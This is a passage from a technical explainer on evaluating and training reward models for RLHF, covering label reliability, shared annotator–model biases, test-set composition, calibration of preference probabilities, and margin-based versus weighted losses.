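| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 56% | 55% |

Both columns reproduce Meta's figures exactly, so we can't tell from the accuracies alone which explanation is right. Meta says that its annotators agreed more often on clearer pairs, which rules out the fourth column's assumption that labels are equally reliable at every quality gap. The reward model could still also get worse as the gap narrows.

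Asking people the same question twice measures label reliability more directly. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some of their judgements after three days. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". Two independent judgements that are each right with probability q will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². By this formula, the first group of labels is about 85% reliable and the second about 71%, so even a perfect reward model would score about 14 points lower on the second group. These estimates are rough, because the difference could be due to chance with so few judgements, and because switching to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the choice.

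Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found unreliable labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. They trained ten reward models on it and, for each held-out pair, averaged how much higher the models scored the response labelled as better. A negative average means the models contradicted the label overall. GPT-4 then labelled the pairs again. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but with only 54.4% where the average was near zero. In the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, where the reward models contradicted the label most strongly, it agreed with 16.4%. If GPT-4 is right about most of those pairs, the reward models' apparent errors on them are mostly correct rankings.

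Unreliable labels may also explain why some very different reward models get similar results. Zhang and colleagues tested several against every individual annotator's choice in MultiPref. Two leading models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 65.1% and 63.8%, while a model with 8 billion parameters scored 66.3%. The smallest model had the advantage of training on MultiPref, but scores would also be this close if unreliable labels limited how accurate any model could be.

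Other errors are clearly the model's. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 of the tasks in RewardBench, another reward model benchmark, that its ten best models most often got wrong. Doctoral students who specialised in language processing relabelled them, with three judgements per task, and the majority label matched the benchmark's 98% of the time. When labels are this reliable, a model that contradicts one is nearly always wrong. The contrast with HH-RLHF probably reflects differences between the datasets.

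The speech experiments show that models also have room to improve on close pairs. Cao and colleagues changed how they trained their generative reward models, giving relatively more credit for ranking close pairs correctly. On the Mandarin recordings, accuracy on pairs within half a point of each other rose from 57.4% to 60.7%, and the other reported gains were around two percentage points. The test labels did not change, so the old model must have been missing differences it could have learned to detect.

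A controlled experiment suggests why this happens. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares learning from a set of true scores with learning from a version that keeps each prompt's responses in the same order but spaces them evenly. With four responses, for instance, scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1 would become −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Even spacing raised accuracy substantially when there was little training data, and the benefit was greatest on the closest 10% and 30% of pairs. It shrank as the amount of data grew. The paper's explanation is that a small error in a learned score can reverse the order of a near-tie but not of a clear pair. More data makes these errors smaller, so some of the fall in accuracy near ties is curable. (Where labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, wider spacing also makes them more reliable, so the experiment doesn't completely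 separate the two causes.)

### When people and reward models share a bias

The formula also assumes that a reward model is no more likely to be wrong when the label is wrong. This is doubtful, because reward models learn from people's labels. If annotators tend to favour long responses, a reward model can learn to do the same, and then the two will often make the same mistake. Measured accuracy becomes

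aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) + 2c,

where c is the covariance between the two kinds of error. It is positive if they coincide more often than chance would predict. With a = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the independent formula gives 58%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the longer response is better in half of a set of near-ties. Annotators choose the better response in 80% of pairs when it is longer and in 40% when it is shorter, so q is 0.6. A perfect reward model scores 60%. A reward model that always prefers the longer response picks the better one only half of the time, but it matches 80% of the labels when the longer response is better and 60% when it is worse. It therefore scores 70%, ten points more than the perfect model.

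There is good reason to expect some overlap of this kind. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to causes such as verbosity and format, which a reward model can easily detect. Differences in taste are more consistent than random slips, and a reward model trained on majority labels will tend to learn the more popular taste.

In the HH-RLHF results, GPT-4 usually agreed with the ten reward models on the pairs where they contradicted the labels most strongly, so reward models don't reproduce every labelling error. But this is weak evidence that their errors are independent of labelling errors, because those pairs were at one extreme of the models' own scores and GPT-4 may share the models' biases. As Zhang and colleagues note, earlier research found that language model judges favour more verbose responses. A better test would have experts carefully relabel a random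 sample of near-ties. If the errors are independent, the reward model should pick the better response equally often whether the original label was right or wrong.

### The mix of pairs in a test set

Because accuracy depends so heavily on the gap, a reward model's overall score depends on the mix of gaps in the test set. The next table applies Meta's accuracies on helpfulness pairs to two invented test sets. It lists the share of pairs in each category, in order from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

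| Shares of the four ratings | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 70.2% | 59.1% | 11.1 points |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 61.7% | 55.0% | 6.7 points |

The same helpfulness model scores 8.5 points lower when the mix of bands in the test set changes. A model that is five points less accurate in every band would score 65.2% on the first test set, and would appear more accurate than the helpfulness model, which scores 61.7% on the second.

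More near-ties also make reward models harder to tell apart. Under the independent formula, the measured difference between two models is (2q − 1) times the true difference. A true advantage of ten points appears as nine points when q is 0.95 and as two points when q is 0.6. Sampling error can easily obscure a two-point difference unless the test is very large.

Benchmark designers choose their mix of pairs in different ways. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on images and text, collected three judgements per pair for its comparisons of long responses and excluded pairs where the majority called a tie or all three annotators disagreed. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) used three small models to estimate each pair's difficulty and kept mainly pairs of medium difficulty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested only on pairs rated "much better", because the other ratings had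 poor repeatability. This left 291 of the 673 pairs that had a stated preference. These choices are all defensible, but they make the resulting accuracies hard to compare.

Excluding ties doesn't remove the problem, since narrow preferences remain. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on only the votes from a chatbot comparison site that had a clear winner. The publicly available model predicted the winner in 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of maths pairs, and the proprietary model did so in 73.9% and 87.5%. The maths pairs may have had wider quality gaps or more reliable votes, or both models may have been better at judging maths. The results aren't split into bands, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

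*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests ties separately, using questions with several valid answers. A reward model does well if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one and the margin between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. Suppose it scores two valid answers 3 and 2.5. It meets both conditions if it scores an invalid answer 1, but only the first if it scores that answer 2.3. The test doesn't require the reward model to prefer one valid answer over another.

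Brocai and Becker recommend taking the gap into account when evaluating judges on pairs. In their simulation, all the judges agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs, but those whose errors fell on widely separated pairs produced much worse overall rankings of the texts. In their experiments with real models, a judge's consistency on the widest quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking. For the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant, though a moderate relationship would have been hard to detect with only 12 combinations of judge and collection.

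### More near-ties as the policy improves

The mix can also change within a single project. Meta collected 14 batches of preference data while developing Llama 2, using its latest models to generate the responses. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply over time, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to improvements in the policy, which meant annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good responses.

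Votes on Chatbot Arena show a related pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes between them, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for pairs whose decisive votes were split almost evenly. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding on draws, perhaps because they measured closeness by overall rating rather than by head-to-head votes.

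A growing share of near-ties makes a reward model's progress hard to track. Suppose the first batch has the easier mix in the table above and the last has the harder one. If the helpfulness model stays the same, its accuracy on new data will fall from 70.2% to 61.7%. If it improves by five points in every band, its accuracy will still fall to 66.7%, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the model was getting worse.

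Testing every version on the same old pairs would keep the mix constant, but those pairs would contain responses from a policy the developer no longer uses. The developer could instead calculate the accuracy in each band of the new data and average those accuracies with fixed weights. With equal weights, Meta's helpfulness model would score 66.0% on every batch as long as its accuracy in each band stayed the same.

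This works only if the bands keep their meaning. Annotators who get used to better responses might call a difference "better" that they would once have called "slightly better", and Meta also asked them to write harder prompts as the project went on. Bands based on vote share might be more stable, because they don't depend on how each annotator interprets the scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) provides some indirect support for this, since it found that agreement between annotators was a more useful signal than stated strength for training reward models. But as the policy improves, the proportion of evenly split votes that reflect equal quality rather than divided taste may also change.

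## Whether reward differences are preference probabilities

Sorting test pairs into bands shows how often a reward model is right about each kind of pair. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss also predicts how often it will be right, because σ(Δ), the sigmoid of the score difference, should equal the share of people who prefer the first response. This prediction matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of each score difference as well as its sign.

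Whether score differences predict votes is a separate question from whether votes reveal the quality gap.

### Calibration for pairs

If a reward model is calibrated, people prefer the first response 80% of the time among pairs with σ(Δ) = 0.8 (Δ ≈ 1.4).

Swapping the two responses turns a prediction of 0.8 into 0.2, so testers can always put the higher-scored response first. Predictions then range from 0.5 to 1, and the share of people who prefer the first response is the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. A calibrated reward model is right only 62% of the time when Δ is 0.5, so low accuracy on pairs with a small Δ is not a fault by this standard.

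A reliability diagram plots the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Few pairs have the same prediction, so testers group similar predictions into bins and plot one point per bin. The reward model is calibrated where points fall on the diagonal, overconfident where they fall below it, and underconfident where they fall above it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs and three bins.

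| Range of σ(Δ) | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 400 | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| 0.67–0.83 | 300 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 0.83–1.00 | 300 | 93% | 81% | 12 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average size of the difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − average prediction_b|,

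where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.079, or about 8 points. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, because a wide bin can contain errors in both directions that cancel out.

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be miscalibrated. If such a model starts out calibrated, doubling all its scores keeps the rankings but makes its predicted preference probabilities too extreme.

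A reward model can also be calibrated but rank responses badly. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a reward model always scores the longer response 0.41 higher, which gives a predicted probability of 60%. This model is calibrated, but its scores depend only on length, so it will score a response recommending a painkiller overdose above a shorter, safe one.

Calibration also doesn't show how much people disagree about an individual pair. If a reward model predicts 80% agreement with its choice on each of 100 pairs, it is perfectly calibrated on them when people split 80 to 20 on every pair. It is also perfectly calibrated when people unanimously agree with its choice on 80 pairs and unanimously reject it on the other 20.

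### What the tests have found

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowdworkers talked to language models and compared two possible responses at each turn. In some conversations they chose the more helpful response, and in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. To test calibration, the researchers trained on 65% of the data and held out 35% instead of their usual 5%. They then plotted accuracy against the score difference Δ and compared it with the curve σ(Δ).

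A reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the curve very closely. One trained and tested on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident: people agreed with it a little more often than it predicted. Bai and colleagues concluded that score differences could be read as preference probabilities, and converted them to Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. A difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate.

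Bai and colleagues limited this conclusion to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they had tested. On other responses, the reward model can be confidently wrong. It correctly ranked 86% of a set of comparisons written by people, but made three very confident errors. In the worst one, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly preferred a detailed explanation with wrong numbers of electors to the better response, which admitted to not knowing. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may have made this error because it had trained only on responses written by language models. Three errors are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

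The 2022 result is old, and it concerns reward models that Anthropic trained and tested on its own data. Researchers who use other people's reward models don't always use the raw predictions as they are. Liu and colleagues needed realistic preference probabilities to study how to detect careless annotators. Where a dataset didn't supply them, they used an open preference model after recalibrating it by histogram binning, which sorts predictions into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin. For example, if people agree with the model 81% of the time when it predicts about 93%, all of those predictions become 81%.

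The resulting probabilities were mostly close to one half on the PKU dataset, while on Skywork they usually favored one response clearly. On PKU and two other datasets with many vague preferences, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels to distinguish careful from careless annotators with reasonable reliability. Recalibrating the predictions was sensible because overconfident ones would have made this number look too small. However, the recalibration corrects only the average for each bin and doesn't show how inaccurate the original predictions were.

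The broadest recent test is by Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They evaluated the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, leaving out its questions with several valid answers. Each remaining item has a prompt and four responses, one of which is correct. The researchers converted the four scores into a probability that each response is the best, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

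P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)).

The formula in the paper's appendix has raw scores in place of the exponentials. That version wouldn't give valid probabilities when some scores are negative, so it is probably a notation error. The paper then pools the predictions for all four positions and calculates ECE with ten bins.

Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks quality better when correctness is a matter of degree than in maths, where one small slip can make the whole answer wrong.

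This test measures top-1 calibration, which concerns the best of four responses. The paper proves that, in general, top-1 calibration and calibration on pairs don't imply each other. Si's snack data illustrate the difference. If fixed tastes explain the choices, nobody ranks M&M's first. Scores that reproduced these first choices would predict that M&M's almost never beat fruit snacks, but people chose M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time.

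RewardBench 2 also has a correct answer to each question instead of a set of votes. The test therefore compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is correct, so a model that accurately predicted people's divided votes could do badly on it. The results are evidence that accuracy and calibration are different properties, but they don't show whether current reward models predict preferences between two responses.

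### Three other meanings of "calibrated"

Some claims about calibration use the term in a different sense. Meta described its Llama 2 reward models as well calibrated because their scores rose with human ratings of individual responses on a seven-point scale. This trend is encouraging, but multiplying every score by ten would preserve it while making the predicted preference probabilities far too extreme.

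*InfAlign* (Balashankar et al., 2024) calibrates a score by replacing it with its rank among responses to the same prompt. If a response outscores 90% of the reference policy's responses, it gets 0.9. This makes scores comparable across prompts without human votes, but it discards the original score differences. A response ranked at 0.9 might be far better than one ranked at 0.5, or only slightly better.

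*CHARM*, from 2025, adjusts reward models that overrate the responses of particular language models. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena to work out how often one language model should beat another, then shifts the reward model's scores so that its predicted win rates match. These win rates are averages over many prompts, so a reward model could match them exactly while making overconfident predictions on half of the individual pairs and underconfident ones on the rest.

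### Why training should produce calibrated differences

There is a good theoretical reason to expect calibration. Suppose a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair. The average loss on that pair is

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(Δ) = p. If 75% of people prefer the first response, training should settle on a Δ of 1.1. (Losses that demand a larger score difference for strongly preferred pairs move this target, so they distort calibration.)

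For this to hold on every pair a developer cares about, people's preferences must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model must be flexible enough to represent them, there must be enough data, and the responses the model scores in use must resemble those it was trained on.

The first condition is hard to meet because a reward model gives each response a single score. For any three responses A, B and C, the score differences from A to B and from B to C must add up to the difference from A to C, so the odds must multiply. If people prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Si's snack choices break this rule. The table gives the Bradley-Terry predictions from scores fitted to only two of the three comparisons.

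| Comparison left out of training | KitKats over M&M's | M&M's over fruit snacks | KitKats over fruit snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 84% | 58% | 61% |
| KitKats and fruit snacks | 84% | 58% | 88% |
| M&M's and fruit snacks | 84% | 23% | 61% |
| KitKats and M&M's | 53% | 58% | 61% |

Each set of scores is perfectly calibrated on the comparisons it was trained on but gives the wrong probability for the one left out. In the third row, the scores also reverse the majority preference on that comparison. People's tastes are the same in every row, so the scores differ only because the training pairs do.

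Munos, Valko and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). If no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on the policy that generated the training responses. Those scores would therefore change as reinforcement learning changes the policy, even if people's preferences stayed the same. They instead propose a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will choose, so its predictions don't have to follow the multiplication rule.

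An experiment by Thies and colleagues suggests that this rule can worsen calibration. They used people's rankings of films and political parties to train a separate classifier for each pair of options, with an extra step to calibrate its predictions. The classifiers were well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when the researchers converted the predictions into one score per option. The classifiers were small and learned from only a few hundred people's rankings, so the size of the effect may differ for language model responses.

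Most preference datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, so a conflict like the one between the snacks can't appear in them. A reward model can pass a calibration test on similar pairs without anyone noticing the problem, which appears when the policy writes a third response.

The second condition, flexibility, matters less for overall calibration than one might expect. A reward model that can't detect the wrong sign in a proof can't predict how people will vote on that pair, but it can still learn how often its judgements of proofs are right. Training encourages this. If a reward model is free to stretch or shrink all its scores, then at the lowest possible training loss

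Σ |Δ| · (c − σ(|Δ|)) = 0,

where the sum covers all training pairs, and c is 1 if the reward model ranks the pair as the label does and 0 if it doesn't. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out on average, with larger score differences counting for more. This holds however little the reward model understands, so good overall calibration is weak evidence that it has learned the right features.

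The third condition matters because the cancellation applies only to the training pairs. A typical pair has a single label. A large reward model trained for long enough can memorise these labels, and training will then keep pushing the scores apart as if every preference were unanimous. This will make its predictions on new pairs overconfident. Bai and colleagues usually went through the data only once, which probably helped to prevent this.

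Measuring lopsided preferences takes especially large amounts of data. A preference of 98% corresponds to a Δ of 3.9, and one of 99.99% to a Δ of 9.2, but a sample of 50 votes could easily be unanimous in both cases. The difference between them counts as an error of only two percentage points in ECE, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning responds to Δ itself, which is more than twice as large in the second case.

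Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how such small errors can spread to other predictions. In their example, a dataset contains a 99% preference for A over C and a 2% preference for C over B, but no comparisons between A and B. Two reward models learn the 2% exactly, but one learns 99.99% instead of 99% and the other learns 98.01%. The first model then predicts that 99.5% of people will prefer A to B, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives the first result as 0.96, but its own formula gives 0.995.) Errors grow like this only when both known preferences are lopsided. For an error in one to grow more than tenfold, the other has to be below about 9% or above 91%.

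Xu and Kankanhalli also tested for the effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third and included no comparisons between the first and third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first animal should beat the third 50% of the time if the second beats the third 1% of the time, and 84% of the time if that figure is 5%. The trained models' preferences did jump from near 0 to near 1 after small changes in the data, although not always where the theory predicted. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models because it trained the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must choose between representing very strong preferences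 faithfully and making the model's other predictions more stable.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because optimisation is meant to change the responses. Bai and colleagues found that reward models became less reliable at high scores as training went on. Calibration on a test set is also specific to the people who labelled it. If some of them were careless, a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly will be underconfident about what attentive readers prefer.

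### What rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct miscalibration. Developers divide every score difference by one number, the temperature T, and choose the T with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Predictions become less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if it is below 1.

This works well when a reward model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere. In the three-bin example, a T of 1.75 would lower the average predictions from 58%, 75% and 93% to about 55%, 65% and 81%, which almost match the observed accuracies. ECE would fall from 0.079 to less than 0.01.

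Temperature scaling doesn't change the rankings, so accuracy doesn't improve and best-of-n selects the same responses. In reinforcement learning, the ideal policy multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is their reward difference and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Dividing Δ by T therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by T, and a developer who has already tuned β by trial and error has in effect chosen a temperature.

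Histogram binning can correct miscalibration whatever the shape of the reliability diagram, for example when a reward model is underconfident on small score differences and overconfident on large ones. But it corrects the probability for each pair separately, so the corrected probabilities may no longer correspond to a single score for each response. This didn't matter to Liu and colleagues, who needed only probabilities, but it makes the results harder to use for a developer who wants scores for reinforcement learning.

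Both methods can also leave large errors in place, because errors on different kinds of prompt may cancel out within a bin. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% on 500 maths pairs and 500 poetry pairs, and people agree with it on 95% of the maths pairs and 65% of the poetry pairs. The overall accuracy is 80%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect and neither method would change anything. But the score difference is 1.4 for every pair, and it should be about 2.9 for maths and 0.6 for poetry. Reinforcement learning would change the policy too little on maths and too much on poetry, and no single value of β could correct both.

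The same can happen with annotator margin. Among the pairs on which a reward model predicts 65%, people may agree with it on 85% of those where they rate one response "significantly better" and 52% of those where they rate one "negligibly better". A reward model can therefore be calibrated overall even if its score differences are too small on clear pairs and too large on near-ties. Some of this is unavoidable, since the annotators' ratings aren't an input to the reward model. The prompt is an input, however, so the model could in principle learn to predict probabilities further from 50% for maths than for poetry.

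Checking for these errors requires a separate reliability diagram for each type of prompt or each level of annotator margin. This takes a lot of data, because even with 100 pairs in a bin, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points when the true accuracy is 80%.

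## Weighting training pairs by strength of preference

The standard loss ignores annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response. A developer can use these ratings in training in three main ways: requiring a larger score difference on pairs with a strong preference, giving those pairs more weight in the loss, or replacing the 0/1 label with a probability. These methods have quite different effects on the score differences that a reward model learns.

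### Three losses

In all three losses, Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

An **additive margin** subtracts a number m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

The margin m is larger for pairs with a stronger preference. When the score difference Δ equals m, the loss is 0.69, the same as the standard loss for a pair with equal scores.

A **loss weight** multiplies the standard loss by a number w:

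loss = −w log σ(Δ).

A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times.

A **soft label** replaces the certainty that one response is better with a target probability t:

loss = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

Papers use the word "margin" for three different methods. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) added a "margin" to the score difference in *Llama 2*. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2-Preference, call their multiplier a "margin term", although they name the resulting loss "Scaled Bradley-Terry". Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) use soft labels in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. A claim that "margin losses" improve reward models could therefore refer to any of the three.

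The slope of each loss with respect to Δ shows how strongly training pushes the two scores apart. With the sign reversed, so that positive numbers mean a push apart, it is:

- 1 − σ(Δ) for the standard loss
- 1 − σ(Δ − m) for an additive margin
- w(1 − σ(Δ)) for a loss weight
- t − σ(Δ) for a soft label.

The table gives the push on three pairs: one the reward model badly misranks, one it scores equally, and one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

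| Loss | Δ = −3 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Additive margin, m = 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Loss weight, w = 3 | 2.86 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Soft label, t = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

An additive margin hardly changes the push on the misranked pair, because the push cannot exceed 1. It mainly affects the pair that the reward model already ranks correctly, making the push there about ten times as strong. A loss weight triples the push on every pair, so in absolute terms it adds most to the misranked pair. With a soft label of 0.9, the push reverses once Δ exceeds 2.2, and training then moves the two scores closer together.

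### The cost in calibration

Suppose many people judge the same pair of responses and a share p of them prefer the first. Let Δ now be the first response's score minus the second's. The standard loss is lowest when Δ = logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), so it favours calibrated score differences. The same setup can show whether the other losses do too.

If a pair always has the same soft target t for the first response, the best fit is Δ = logit t. This does not depend on the share p, so the reward model is calibrated on the pair only if t = p. A vote share from a large panel would meet this condition, but a fixed target for whichever response each annotator prefers would not. For example, with p = 0.8 and a target of 0.9 for the preferred response, the average target for the first response is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the fitted probability is too low.

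With a loss weight, the best-fitting odds are

e^Δ = (p/(1 − p)) · (w₁/w₂),

where w₁ is the weight on judgements for the first response and w₂ is the weight on judgements for the second. If the weights are equal they cancel, leaving Δ = logit p. If wins for the first response carry a weight of 2 and wins for the second a weight of 1, a true share of 70% is fitted as 82%.

With an additive margin that applies whichever response wins, the pushes in the two directions balance when

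p(1 − σ(Δ − m)) = (1 − p)σ(Δ + m).

Writing x for e^Δ turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)e^m x − p = 0.

At m = 0, the positive solution is x = p/(1 − p), the standard result. For larger margins, the fitted probability is further from one half than the true share is.

| True share preferring the first response | Equal weights | Weights of 2 and 1 | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
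|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 68% | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 81% | 96% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 90% | 98% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99.7% |

Temperature scaling can't undo this because it divides every score difference by the same number. A margin of 3 multiplies the score difference by 5.7 when the true share is 60%, by 3.0 when it is 80%, and by 2.0 when it is 95%. A developer could use the quadratic to recover the true share if the margin for each pair were known, but there are no annotators to supply it when the model is in use.

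Giving a pair the same weight whichever response wins is the safest choice for calibration, but it is completely safe only if the reward model can fit every pair separately. Suppose the model can't distinguish 500 clear pairs from 500 near-ties and gives them all the same Δ. People agree with its ranking on 85% of the clear pairs and 52% of the near-ties. Trained with the standard loss, it would predict 68.5% agreement for every pair, which is right on average. With a weight of 3 on the clear pairs, it would predict (3 × 85 + 52)/4, or about 77%, which is the right average for a dataset with three times as many clear pairs.

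Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Vote shares are a poor measure of the quality gap when nearly everyone agrees. Annotators may reject a spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error almost unanimously, even though the medical error is much worse. Reported strength could separate these cases. It could also break an even split. If half of the annotators call the first essay "significantly better" (m = 3) and the other half call the second "slightly better" (m = 1), the additive margin gives Δ = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The first essay scores higher because its supporters feel more strongly. A developer might well want this, but Δ no longer predicts votes, since σ(1) implies that 73% prefer the first essay and the actual vote was 50–50. Δ also doesn't measure the quality gap in a fixed unit, because the developer chose the margins.

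### Llama 2's margins, and why Llama 3 dropped them

Touvron and colleagues tested two sets of margins on the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model. From "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
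| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The overall gains are half a point or less. The paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of pairs in each band, so some of these differences may be noise. For a sense of scale, an accuracy of 80% measured on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.9 points. (A comparison of two models on the same pairs is usually more precise than this, because they make many of the same errors.)

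The effect on the scores was easier to see. Touvron and colleagues found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more, as expected from the quadratic. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution, and suggested reward calibration as future work. If the true share is 80% and the KL penalty has β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds between the two responses by 4 without a margin and by about 60 with a margin of 3.

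*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports a similar comparison on HH-RLHF, in which GPT-4 rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale close to Meta's. Adding margins raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had rated, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test set. Both reward models were weak, however, as others in the same paper reached about 72% on that test set without margins.

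Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling", not to the margin making the reward model worse or its scores too extreme. This is plausible because a reward model can learn from binary labels alone that one kind of difference matters more than another, if it sees enough similar pairs and annotators agree more often about the more important difference. Strength ratings provide the same information with less data, so they add less as the data grow. An earlier controlled experiment found that evenly spaced scores also helped most when training data were scarce. Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training, which may also have reduced the margin's benefit.

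Lambert writes that using the magnitude of preferences "has not converged as a standard practice" and that most developers reduce their data to chosen and rejected responses.

### Margins against weights on the same data

The most direct comparison of additive margins and loss weights comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, coding the strength of each preference as 1 ("slightly better"), 2 ("better") or 3 ("much better"). One version used these numbers as margins and another as weights. They ran the comparison twice, starting once from the language model itself and once from a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows overall scores on RewardBench.

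| Loss | From the language model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Additive margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The loss weight did best both times. It was also the only method that improved on the ratings model's score of 93.0 before training on pairs. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. This matters because weights that average more than 1 can otherwise act partly like a higher learning rate.

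Wang and colleagues argue that the additive margin assumes too much, since it assumes the score difference should be at least as large as the annotator's rating. There is no reason why "much better" should correspond to a difference of 3 on a scale whose unit is learned in training. Weighting the loss assumes only that strongly preferred pairs should count more. Meta's small and large margins gave very similar accuracies, though, so the size of the margin may not matter much within that range.

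Data preparation also limits what this experiment can show. The researchers excluded pairs whose average rating rounded to zero, and the 10% of tasks on which even the three most similar ratings were far apart. Every remaining pair therefore had a fairly reliable direction and strength of preference. Loss weights might do less well with a single hurried rating per pair, since an annotator's error counts three times as much in the loss if they call the wrong response "much better".

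They also tested the three losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of response y, so each pair still has a Δ and the same losses apply. The results were very close:

| Loss in DPO | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
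| Additive margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Loss weight | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

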